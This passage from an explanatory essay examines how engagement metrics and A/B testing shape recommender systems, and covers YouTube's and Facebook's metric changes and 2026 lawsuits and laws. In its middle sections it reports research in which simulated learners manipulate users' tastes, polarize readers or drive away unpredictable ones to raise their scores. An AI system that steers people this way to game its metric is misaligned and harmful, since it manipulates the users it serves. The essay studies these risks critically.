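A second design let them watch the learning as it happened. Every day, they showed the new version to a fresh random group for that day only, and compared that group with the one that had seen the new version all along. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so only their histories differed.

Over time, users' willingness to click settled at a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. The change roughly followed an exponential curve:

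change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here τ sets how fast users learn, measured in days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra ads raise revenue by 2% at first, that users eventually click 3% less, and that τ is 60 days. After two weeks, only about a fifth of the learning has happened, and revenue is still up by about 1.4%. Once the learning is complete, revenue is down by about 1.1%. A company that relied on a two-week test would ship a change that eventually loses money.

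Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. In the 2022 post *Focus on the Long-term*, Linden credits a research paper of the same title (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) with showing that Google makes more money in the long run with fewer ads. The paper's abstract more cautiously predicts a "neutral, or even positive" effect on business from fewer ads across the internet.

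These cases support the claim that nobody chose the side effects, and they also show companies undoing them. But the companies had a commercial reason to look for these effects, because annoyed customers leave and Google loses revenue when people ignore ads. They would have no such reason to look for a harm that never reduces revenue.

### What a two-week test misses

Slow effects are the most obvious gap, although engineers often see them where there are none. Kohavi and colleagues found that most apparent trends in the first days of a test are statistical accidents. They found no test in which a significant loss became a significant gain, or the reverse, as users got used to a feature. But their data also contain effects that outlast a test. Three months after a bug gave some Bing users a very bad experience, those users still hadn't fully returned to their earlier behaviour.

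Tests also miss effects on people outside them. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that an experiment that assigns users to groups can't measure how a change affects advertisers or publishers, or how they respond. Such an experiment also can't measure the effect on the family of someone who stays up watching videos.

Other effects reach both groups. A/B tests require that what happens to the treatment group leaves the control group alone, and social media often breaks this condition. If a new weight leads people in the treatment group to write angrier replies, people in the control group read them too. Creators who adapt to a new ranking formula publish the same videos for everyone. The test measures only the difference between the groups:

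measured effect = effect on the treatment group − effect on the control group

If a change makes the whole platform 2% worse for both groups, the measured effect is zero.

### Holdouts, guardrails and long-run surrogates

Holdout groups help detect harms that are too small to see one at a time. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that Facebook withholds its tested changes from such a group to measure their combined effect over a longer period. In the example with 1,000 tests, welfare would be 11% lower among ordinary users than in a holdout group that had kept the old product. By the same rule of thumb, detecting this difference would take about 1,300 users per group, compared with 25 million for the average single change.

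A company can't tell from a holdout which of the 159 changes did the damage, though, and undoing all of them would also undo the gains. Bing changed its holdout group every year, so it could miss harm that takes longer than a year to develop. People in a holdout are also still affected by how the platform has changed everyone else's posts. And the company still has to measure welfare, because if it recorded only watch time and revenue, the changes would look successful even if they harmed users.

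A guardrail metric is one that a change may not worsen much, even if the change improves the OEC. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) cites page load time as one. Microsoft's teams expect small losses on guardrails and generally forbid large ones. This blocks large harms but lets small ones accumulate. Suppose the company in the example could measure welfare perfectly and blocked every change that lowered it by more than 0.5%. It would block only about 7 of the 159 changes, and welfare would still fall by about 8% while the metric rose by about 78%.

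Bing adopted a stricter rule to keep its site fast. Its engineers deliberately slowed the site in a series of tests and found that every 100 milliseconds changed revenue by 0.6%, or $18 million a year. Bing then held back any feature that slowed the site by more than a few milliseconds until the team had made up the time elsewhere. Kohavi and Thomke say the rule was meant to stop small delays from many features from adding up. A company could set a similar limit on regret or lost sleep, but it would need a way to measure them and probably an equally persuasive reason to enforce the limit.

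The third remedy is a long-run surrogate, a quantity that a company can measure now to predict what users will do later. Hohnhold and colleagues used their long studies to build a model that predicts ads blindness from the quality of ads. They included its predictions in the OEC for Google's ads, so teams could account for the slow effect without waiting for it. But each long study took about three months and produced only one data point, so they had very few data points to build the model from, and several came from similar changes. The model worked for changes to the number and ranking of ads, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

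A surrogate is still a proxy, and a team that optimizes it can change the product so much that the old studies no longer apply. Faster search makes this more likely. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes another system of AI agents for improving recommenders, notes that as a recommender matures, the expected gains shrink while the number of plausible ideas grows. Agents can try far more of those ideas, but it still takes months to see how users respond to a change.

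## How a short-sighted model can come to steer its users

Training a model to predict the next click doesn't reward it for changing the user. The inner loop corrects the model one impression at a time, so if Monday's recommendation makes the user easier to predict on Friday, that doesn't affect Monday's correction. A model that learns only from the immediate result of each prediction is called a myopic learner.

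Any recommender changes its users in some way, since people spend hours looking at what it selects. Steering, more narrowly, means shifting users in a particular direction because that shift raises the metric. It is hard to see how a short-sighted model could learn to steer when nothing in its training rewards steering.

### Incentives that training does not find

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) proposes an explanation for how a short-sighted model can come to steer its users. If a company judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, the score can rise because the model gets better at predicting or because users become easier to predict. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own earlier output. Such a shift can be harmless or even intended, as when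 a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes.

A news recommender could shift its inputs by changing who uses it. If it promotes inflammatory articles, moderate readers may leave, and the readers who stay may be easier to predict. It could also change what a given reader clicks on, because people tend to find a false story more believable after seeing it once.

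Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would show that behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour. In the news example, an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers is present, but it stays hidden from a myopic learner, whose training includes nothing about who comes back. A different training procedure might reveal it, but the learner might still not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to predict which articles drive people away.

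Hiding an incentive can be a sensible way to control a system. But engineers may not know that the incentive exists, or that their training procedure happens to hide it. They could then reveal it by changing the procedure for an unrelated reason.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests in which a learner can do better by influencing its own future inputs. In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for any single round is zero for both. But whenever its guess for the first number exceeds 0.5, the second number will be zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Guessing just above 0.5 for the first number raises the average error on that number from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the error on the second number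 from the next round. A learner that always guessed this way would average about 1.25 per round, even though each high guess makes the current round worse.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 0.5 more in the current round, whatever it did in the last one, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −0.5. The learner was trained only on the current round's reward, so it should defect. A learner passes this test by defecting, because cooperation represents the kind of investment in the future that a myopic learner shouldn't make.

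With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes machine-learning systems by training many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as how fast each one learns. The metric stayed the same and each learner still trained only on immediate results, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed.

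They failed because the outer loop compares whole learners. The inner loop compares single actions, and defecting always looks like the better action. But on the round the outer loop uses for its comparison, a learner that has been cooperating for a while earns 0 and one that has been defecting earns −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator.

A longer time horizon is only part of the explanation, since learners sometimes failed even when the outer loop compared them after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so cooperation and good rewards go together. To check this, the researchers ran Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action brings, without an outer loop. It failed in 10 of 30 runs that used a contrived start, with an artificial memory of a bad defection and a fixed opening state. Without that start, it always learned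 to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so the cooperator gains no advantage over its rivals. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. One exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

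### The simulated news recommender

The third experiment had ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrived, and a small neural network predicted which article the reader would click. The system put one article at the top based on that prediction. Readers of that type then became more or less loyal to the site, depending on how much the top article interested them, and their interest in that article's topic grew. Krueger and colleagues built this drift into the simulation and wanted to know whether an outer loop would make it faster or larger.

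They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, once with population-based training and once without. In population-based training, an outer loop overwrote the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every ten steps, and did nothing else. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests moved further from where they had started. After a few hundred steps, the readership had typically collapsed to a single type.

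A more accurate recommender might change people more however it was trained, so Krueger and colleagues compared learners at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with less drift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy, and with more drift above it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, strong learners trained with the outer loop owed more of their accuracy to changes in their readers than equally accurate learners trained without it did.

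Context swapping failed in this simulation because, once the copies had drifted apart, each had different readers, and the best recommendation in one could be wrong in another. Swapping mostly hampered ordinary learners and barely reduced the drift under population-based training. The researchers call the simulation extremely crude, and their results held only if the readership started out fairly even and changed faster than readers' interests did.

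### How closely A/B testing resembles the outer loop

Krueger and colleagues did not study a company's tests, so applying their results to A/B testing is an inference. An A/B test keeps each user in the same group throughout and compares what the groups did, so if a variant changes its users, the effects of that change count towards its score. Shipping the winning variant is then much like replacing the least accurate learner with a copy of the most accurate one.

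Take two invented variants, each tested against the existing product. Variant A predicts better and raises watch time by 0.5% from the first day. Variant B predicts no better, but it makes its users slightly fonder of videos that are easy to recommend, which adds another 0.1% each day from the second day on. Averaged over a test of T days, B's effect is

0.1% × (T − 1) / 2

This comes to 0.3% in a one-week test, so A wins, but 0.65% in a two-week test, so B wins. The ranking model inside B can be entirely short-sighted, and the engineers who ship it may believe they have improved its predictions.

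This effect is probably weaker at real companies. The failures in the two small tests depended on large populations of learners (the researchers tried up to 1,000), whereas a company usually tests a few variants that somebody proposed for a reason. Most company tests are also short, and users' tastes may change too slowly to matter within two weeks. The first limit is weaker at YouTube and Kuaishou, where AI agents now write variants and produce many more of them.

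Population-based training also copies everything the winner has learned, including what it learned from the users it changed, whereas a company mainly copies the winning design. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes YouTube tests in which the test groups were so small that almost all the training data came from users of the existing system. A variant in those tests could win by changing its users but could hardly learn from the change.

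A company could imitate context swapping by reassigning all users at random every day. This would spread the users B had changed evenly over both groups, and B would lose its advantage. But the company would also no longer be able to detect slow harms. Google's engineers detected ads blindness only because they kept some users on the same version for months. Longer tests and long-run surrogates therefore help a company notice that it is wearing its users out, but they also give a variant more credit for making users easier to please.

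### Rewarding more than the next click

Some companies extend the horizon on purpose. Chen and colleagues used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method, to train a recommender at YouTube. Instead of predicting one reaction, the system learns a policy, meaning a probability of recommending each video given the user's history. Each recommendation gets credit for the rewards that follow it:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

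Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward from the next recommendation, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training raises the probability of recommendations that were followed by a high R. Suppose a user would watch video A for 5 minutes and then stay for another 40, but would watch video B for 15 minutes and then stay for another 10. A myopic learner scored on watch time favors B. With γ at 1, REINFORCE favors A, because it credits A with 45 minutes and B with 25.

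A system like this has a revealed incentive to influence what users do next. At YouTube, though, Chen and colleagues added up rewards over only 4 to 10 hours. That is long enough to reward a video that starts an evening of viewing, but too short to reward a change of taste that takes months. Their system was also only one of many that supplied candidate videos, which a separate model then ranked.

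Most of the paper deals with a different way in which a recommender can push its users around. The system learned from logs that older recommenders had produced, and a video can look good in a log simply because an older system showed it often. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items, where item *i* earns a reward of *i*, and an old policy that favours the worst items, choosing item *i* with probability (11 − i)/55. A learner that ignores this bias ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward times its old probability:

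new probability = i(11 − i) / 220

It therefore chooses the middle items, 5 and 6, most often, at about 14% each, and the best item less than 5% of the time. Weighting each logged example by the new policy's probability of that choice divided by the old policy's corrects this and leads the learner to the best item. In a live test, this correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently recommended videos, but did not significantly change watch time.

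A further correction, for recommending many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85%. Each version that YouTube launched became the control and the source of data for the next test, so the gains can't be added together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. The gains also don't show what the longer horizon achieved, because both groups in every test used the same reward. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by applying off-policy correction across several successive recommendations.

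### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) examined what a longer horizon could lead to. They call user tampering *learnable* if a recommender can influence a user's hidden interests and would earn more reward by doing so. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. The second definition separates steering from ordinary influence, since a recommender meets it only if its effect on users' interests changes what it recommends.

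Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated three news sources (left-wing, centrist and right-wing) and a recommender that shows each user 30 articles. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on research on polarization, they assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

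If the recommender showed this user 30 left-wing articles, it would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose that showing eight right-wing articles first (the number is invented) raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to 75%. The eight would earn 0.8 clicks on average and the 22 left-wing articles that followed would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, the recommender inferred which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, and in the second half it switched to the user's own side. Centrists, who were not subject to this effect, got centrist articles. The pattern also appeared with simulated users not used in training.

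A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though a mostly harmless one did about as well. The comparison is imperfect, however, because about three of the crude recommender's ten random articles come from the opposing side, so it polarizes users a little by accident. The researchers also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best possible strategy. Their result is therefore strong evidence about which strategy earns a high reward in the simulation, but weaker evidence that a large commercial system, which has no such guarantee, would find it.

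One proposed fix is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a user's earlier tastes would predict, so that changing those tastes brings no extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people's tastes also change on their own. Someone who becomes interested in politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

### Estimating preference shifts before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tries to get around this problem by defining "safe shifts", changes in taste that a designer is willing to trust. One candidate is no change. Another is the change that would happen if a recommender picked items at random, which the paper calls the natural shift. Before launching a new recommender, a company would train a model on its logs to predict how users' tastes would change under it, then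 compare the prediction with the safe shifts.

They tested the idea on simulated users. For each recommender, they measured engagement under the tastes that users ended up with. They then asked how much engagement the same items would have produced if users had kept their initial tastes, or had changed only in the natural way. A recommender that scores well on the first measure and badly on the other two has succeeded by changing its users. They also trained recommenders to maximize all three measures together, which penalizes such changes:

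| Recommender | Actual tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and made users' tastes converge. Its choices would have been worthless to those users if they had kept their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction but less strongly, so a short horizon reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

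In Carroll and colleagues' figures, engagement with the penalty is about 30% lower than without it and 8% below the myopic recommender's, though they describe the reduction as slight. A company that chooses recommenders by engagement would reject the penalized version in its first A/B test.

These scores rely on perfect knowledge of the simulated users, which no company has of real ones. A model learned only from logs still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it estimated one unpenalized recommender's total score at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so it failed to detect much of the damage.

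Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the idea of a natural shift. Random recommendations are a convenient baseline, but they ignore what users want to become. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would be helping him, but the penalty would still apply. They suggest that recommenders learn such preferences about preferences and ask for consent before changing someone's tastes. They admit that a recommender might then change the preferences about preferences too.

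### Russell's claim about predictable users

A recommender could get more clicks by making its users more predictable, as Russell claims in *Human Compatible*. Suppose a reader wants sport on a random half of days and politics on the rest. A recommender with one slot to fill will be right half the time. If the reader comes to want politics every day, it can be right every time. But predictability alone doesn't produce clicks, since a reader who never clicks is also perfectly predictable.

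The simulations support the claim less directly than they may seem to. Krueger and colleagues scored their recommender on accuracy, so predictable readers raised its score by definition. To create the incentive that Russell describes, Carroll and colleagues made simulated users with certain tastes choose less randomly, and the long-horizon recommender acted on that incentive. In the study by Kasirzadeh and Evans, polarized users were valuable mainly because they clicked more. Together, these studies make it plausible that a learner with a long enough horizon will exploit changeable tastes if doing so raises its score, but each study assumed that changing real people's tastes would raise it.

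Ashton and Franklin repeat Russell's claim as though simulations had established it. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, more cautiously write that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured" and that they chose a setting where the incentive would have an effect. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, went further and rewarded simulated recommenders for shifting users' political beliefs. He states that his thesis doesn't prove that this happens, or even that current methods could do it to real users.

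Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that better predictions on a real platform could come from a better model, from changed users or from both. A company could try to separate the two causes by keeping a holdout group on an older recommender for a year. It would then show the holdout group and its other users the same random selection of items for a day, train an identical new model on each group's choices, and see which group was easier to predict.

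If the ordinary users were more predictable, part of Russell's claim would be right. We still wouldn't know whether the system had narrowed their tastes because doing so increased its reward, or whether people get used to what they are shown. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, answering that would require retraining the recommender in a world where recommendations don't affect anyone's interests, which is possible only in a simulation.

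## How YouTube and Facebook changed their metrics, and what each change caused

A large platform retrains its ranking model constantly, and an A/B test takes a few weeks. In the slowest loop, managers replace the metric that this work is meant to raise, which happens every few years. Somebody notices that the old metric rewards something bad, the company chooses a new one, and the faster loops start optimizing for it. YouTube changed its metric in 2012 and Facebook in 2018. A former Facebook employee later released internal documents that show what staff knew about the effects of the change.

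### YouTube: from views to watch time

In early 2011, YouTube's recommendations aimed for as many views as possible. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took charge of them that year, described the results in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Machine learning sharply increased views, which seemed like success until his team looked at what people were doing. Someone searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would give up and try another video, perhaps several, and YouTube would count a view each time. Bing had the same problem when a bug made its search results worse and so raised the number of queries.

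On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor instead. Its notice to video makers, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), explained the change by asking whether they would recommend to a friend the 20 television shows they had flipped past or the ones they had watched. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow remembers alternating between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising.

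YouTube could accept such a drop because it believed the new metric was a better proxy. The metric also suited its business, since people who watch for longer see more ads. In a statement that August, YouTube treated more viewing as a sign that people were happier, then mentioned the extra revenue for its partners. It also wanted each suggestion to increase viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". This was six years before Chen and colleagues published their work on longer horizons.

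The switch seems to have fixed the problem that prompted it. Goodrow told Businessworld that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. Reports of viewing time in 2012 conflict. Business Insider reported that average viewing time rose from one minute to four within a year, while Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported a rise from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. Softpedia also reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views. YouTube, which had the full logs but also a greater stake in the result, claimed that total viewing had risen immediately.

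In 2012, people watched a little over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, or about 130 million a day. YouTube's managers set a goal of a billion hours a day, more than seven times as much, and the company announced in February 2017 that viewers had reached it. Business Insider reported that after the switch, watch time grew 50% a year. At that rate, a sevenfold rise takes about five years. Phones and faster connections would have produced some of this growth under any metric, but steady growth like this is what one would expect if selection on a metric works.

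Watch time had a flaw too, because it counted an hour of a good lecture the same as an hour of a gripping conspiracy theory. According to Fortune (2019), critics inside and outside YouTube said that the focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In January 2019, the company announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as promotions of miracle cures. By the end of that year, it claimed that Americans' viewing of such videos had fallen by 70%, counting only recommended videos from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to.

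This limit constrained the recommender without changing its goal, so a video just outside the definition of "borderline" could still be promoted for holding people's attention. Fortune reported that YouTube was also developing a metric called "quality watch time" but hadn't settled how it would work. The choice mattered because YouTube used such metrics to decide how to pay its staff as well as how to build its recommender. The company declined to comment on its new metrics, but a spokeswoman defended the 2012 switch as a way to reduce clickbait.

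### Facebook: from time spent to "meaningful social interactions"

Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would prioritize posts that start conversations between people. He told CNN that the company had been "slightly overvaluing" the time people spent on it and undervaluing their interactions with one another.

Facebook also had a more urgent reason. In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. This comes from the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to Congress and the US securities regulator in 2021, and that CNN's Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes in detail. Facebook's staff needed just over a month to build the first version of a new metric, which they called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It gave points for each interaction:

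| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (including the angry face), or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it contained at least about five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

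To set the points, Facebook staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who responded to them than about how. Staff also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people would write as a result. The points therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, objected that Facebook apparently hadn't asked people about the content of posts or comments.

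That omission matters because an insult earned as many points as a thank-you, as with replies on X. Take two invented posts, and suppose that everyone who responds is equally close to the author:

| | Likes | Angry faces | Long comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 60 | 0 | 2 | 120 |
| Political post | 10 | 20 | 6 | 290 |

The photo pleased more people, but the political post scores more than twice as many points, so a feed ranked by predicted points would put it first.

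The change succeeded by Facebook's own measures. In November 2019, a researcher found that it had raised interactions, daily users and revenue during 2018. It had also raised the time people spent looking at their feeds, which Facebook had just announced it was overvaluing. In early 2019, however, the ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped increase the number of visits, and that ranking public content was a better way to do so.

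Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since Facebook had counted likes, comments and shares before. She also said a lot of research had gone into it and Facebook had tested it at three strengths before launch. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts, thought a change this large called for thousands of tests. But even thousands of A/B tests might have missed the problem if publishers and politicians changed what they posted, because users in both groups would have seen the changed posts.

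### Did anyone choose the side effects?

Some effects clearly surprised Facebook. In Myanmar, people regard a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, yet at the end of 2019 it still earned as many points as any other reaction. In April 2018, Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing daily users on Android phones in India. The company made up for the loss by showing more recommended video, and by the end of September it was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries.

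Facebook responded much more slowly to anger. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the posts were more negative. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is only a correlation, since a shocking story can attract both clicks and furious comments. Still, the researcher warned that Facebook was feeding its users "fast-food" and that some publishers would take advantage. In April 2019, colleagues recorded complaints from several European political parties, which said the 2018 change had pushed them towards far more negative posts. Politicians have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own campaigns, but the complaints are somewhat more credible because parties in different countries told the same story.

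Facebook first cut the angry face from 5 points to 1.5. In September 2020, it told staff that the angry face would soon be worth zero points, and that it would stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. If nothing else in the example changes, the political post's score falls from 290 to 220 when an angry face is worth 1.5 points, and to 190 when it is worth zero. The post still scores far higher than the photo, because most of its points come from the argument in the comments.

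Facebook thus took about five months to respond to the loss of Indian users across 11 countries, but almost two years to stop rewarding angry faces after the researcher's warning. The difference is partly innocent, because a drop in daily users shows up on a dashboard that everyone watches, while the warning about anger came from one employee citing a correlation. Large companies produce many internal memos that turn out to be wrong, and Haugen, a critic of the company, chose which documents to copy. The spokeswoman said that Facebook continually refines the formula in response to research and user feedback.

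That explanation is incomplete. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal described an April 2020 internal memo about a proposal to stop favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing. Facebook had already done this for posts about civic and health topics. According to the memo, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other posts if it meant a material loss of MSI. Managers knew of the problem and had a remedy already working on part of the site, but they declined to extend it because it would reduce engagement.

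The outer loop normally leads to decisions like this, even if nobody wants the harm. If a harm comes from something that raises the metric, a fix will usually lower the metric and fail its A/B test, as Carroll and colleagues' penalized recommender would.

So nobody chose the side effects at first, but managers did choose to let some of them continue, even if they would gladly have removed the harm without giving anything up. Outside criticism can also change what managers choose, and in July 2020 it helped determine a ranking weight. The staff revising the weights asked the communications department whether a value of 0 or 0.5 for the angry face would be easier to defend to outsiders, and they picked 0.

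### Who can change a metric when the company won't

In theory, a competitor could offer a feed that people would like better. Cooper and Arnao argue that the existing companies have little reason to do so, because a few advertising-funded companies dominate social media and users are reluctant to leave a platform where everyone they know is. TikTok is a problem for this argument, since it broke into the market and attracted an enormous number of users. Cooper and Arnao reply that it did so with a recommender that was even better at maximizing engagement, which YouTube and Instagram then copied. This seems right, but it suggests that more competition won't change the metric as long as every competitor sells its users' attention to advertisers. Cooper and Arnao also list several other remedies, including rules against manipulative design.

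In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said YouTube and Instagram had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors found both companies negligent and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They also found that the companies knew their products could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. Half the award was punitive, because the jurors decided the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud".

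The jury found that the harm was not an innocent side effect, but the verdict covers one person and wasn't unanimous. It also didn't address ranking weights. American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the court told jurors to disregard the content the plaintiff had seen. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. They had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her troubles. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it resembles television more than social media, and that she had averaged one minute a day on its endless feed of short videos.

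A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The $6 million award is small for either company, but the woman's case was a test for thousands of others, and the same award in 3,000 cases would total $18 billion. There had been no second verdict by the end of October. The next two teenagers' cases ended in settlements or withdrawals, and a school district settled with all the companies it had sued (Hindustan Times, *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen's social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta then settled with two more teenagers around the start of their trial, which left Snap as the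 only defendant (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026).

State governments have obtained more from Meta than any jury has. In August 2026, during another trial, the company agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). It also agreed to changes for users under 18, which include a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, hidden like counts and the option of a chronological feed (News Anyway, *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty*, 2026). An independent auditor will check whether the measures work.

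None of this specifies what Meta should optimize, but the daily limit changes what optimization can achieve. If a teenager already uses the full two hours every day, a more compelling feed can't increase their viewing time. Meta still has an incentive to make the feed more compelling for someone who spends 40 minutes a day on the apps.

The settlement also shows why a company might hesitate to limit use before its rivals do, because a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok. Holt (2026) reports in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* that Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to adopt time limits too. The states receive the full sum only if those two make similar concessions, and Meta's limit lasts five years, or ten if other platforms join. Meta has made its own restraint depend partly on its rivals', which may be self-serving but isn't unreasonable.

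European regulators have targeted platform design directly. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people turn off recommendations based on profiling, but regulators complained that companies didn't make this simple enough, according to The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules*. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including its endless scrolling and highly personalized recommender, breached the act. TikTok rejected the finding.

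Australia passed its own law, the Digital Duty of Care, on 25 November 2026. It requires platforms to let users choose between recommended posts and posts from accounts they follow. Some coverage, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), overstated the plan by presenting it as a switch to chronological feeds by default. Rashina Hoda, a software engineering professor quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, worries that inertia will keep people on the recommended feed. Meta and other companies say that people claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but always engage less with chronological ones. Hutchinson points out that lower engagement is bad for the companies but may not be bad for anyone else.

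An opt-out lets individuals escape the metric without changing it for those who stay. The law also requires platforms to assess the risks of their design at least once a year and to notify the regulator before making significant changes that could create new risks, for example through addictive features, according to Goel (2026) in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*. Fines can reach 5% of global turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater, and users can sue. DIGI, the technology industry's lobby group, calls the law rushed and vague and objects to the regulator's powers to look into how people use online services, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*.

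Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants* reports that the law takes effect 12 months after its passage, so nobody knows yet how well it will work. The duty to announce significant changes would have covered Facebook's switch to MSI, but would probably miss harm that builds up through thousands of small changes. The yearly assessments are more likely to detect that harm, provided the company keeps a holdout group and measures something other than engagement.

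## How creators and publishers adapt to the ranking

European parties complained to Facebook that its 2018 metric had led them to write more negative posts. If they were right, the metric affected what parties wrote as well as how posts were ranked, and the additional negative posts were available to every user, whatever formula ranked that user's feed.

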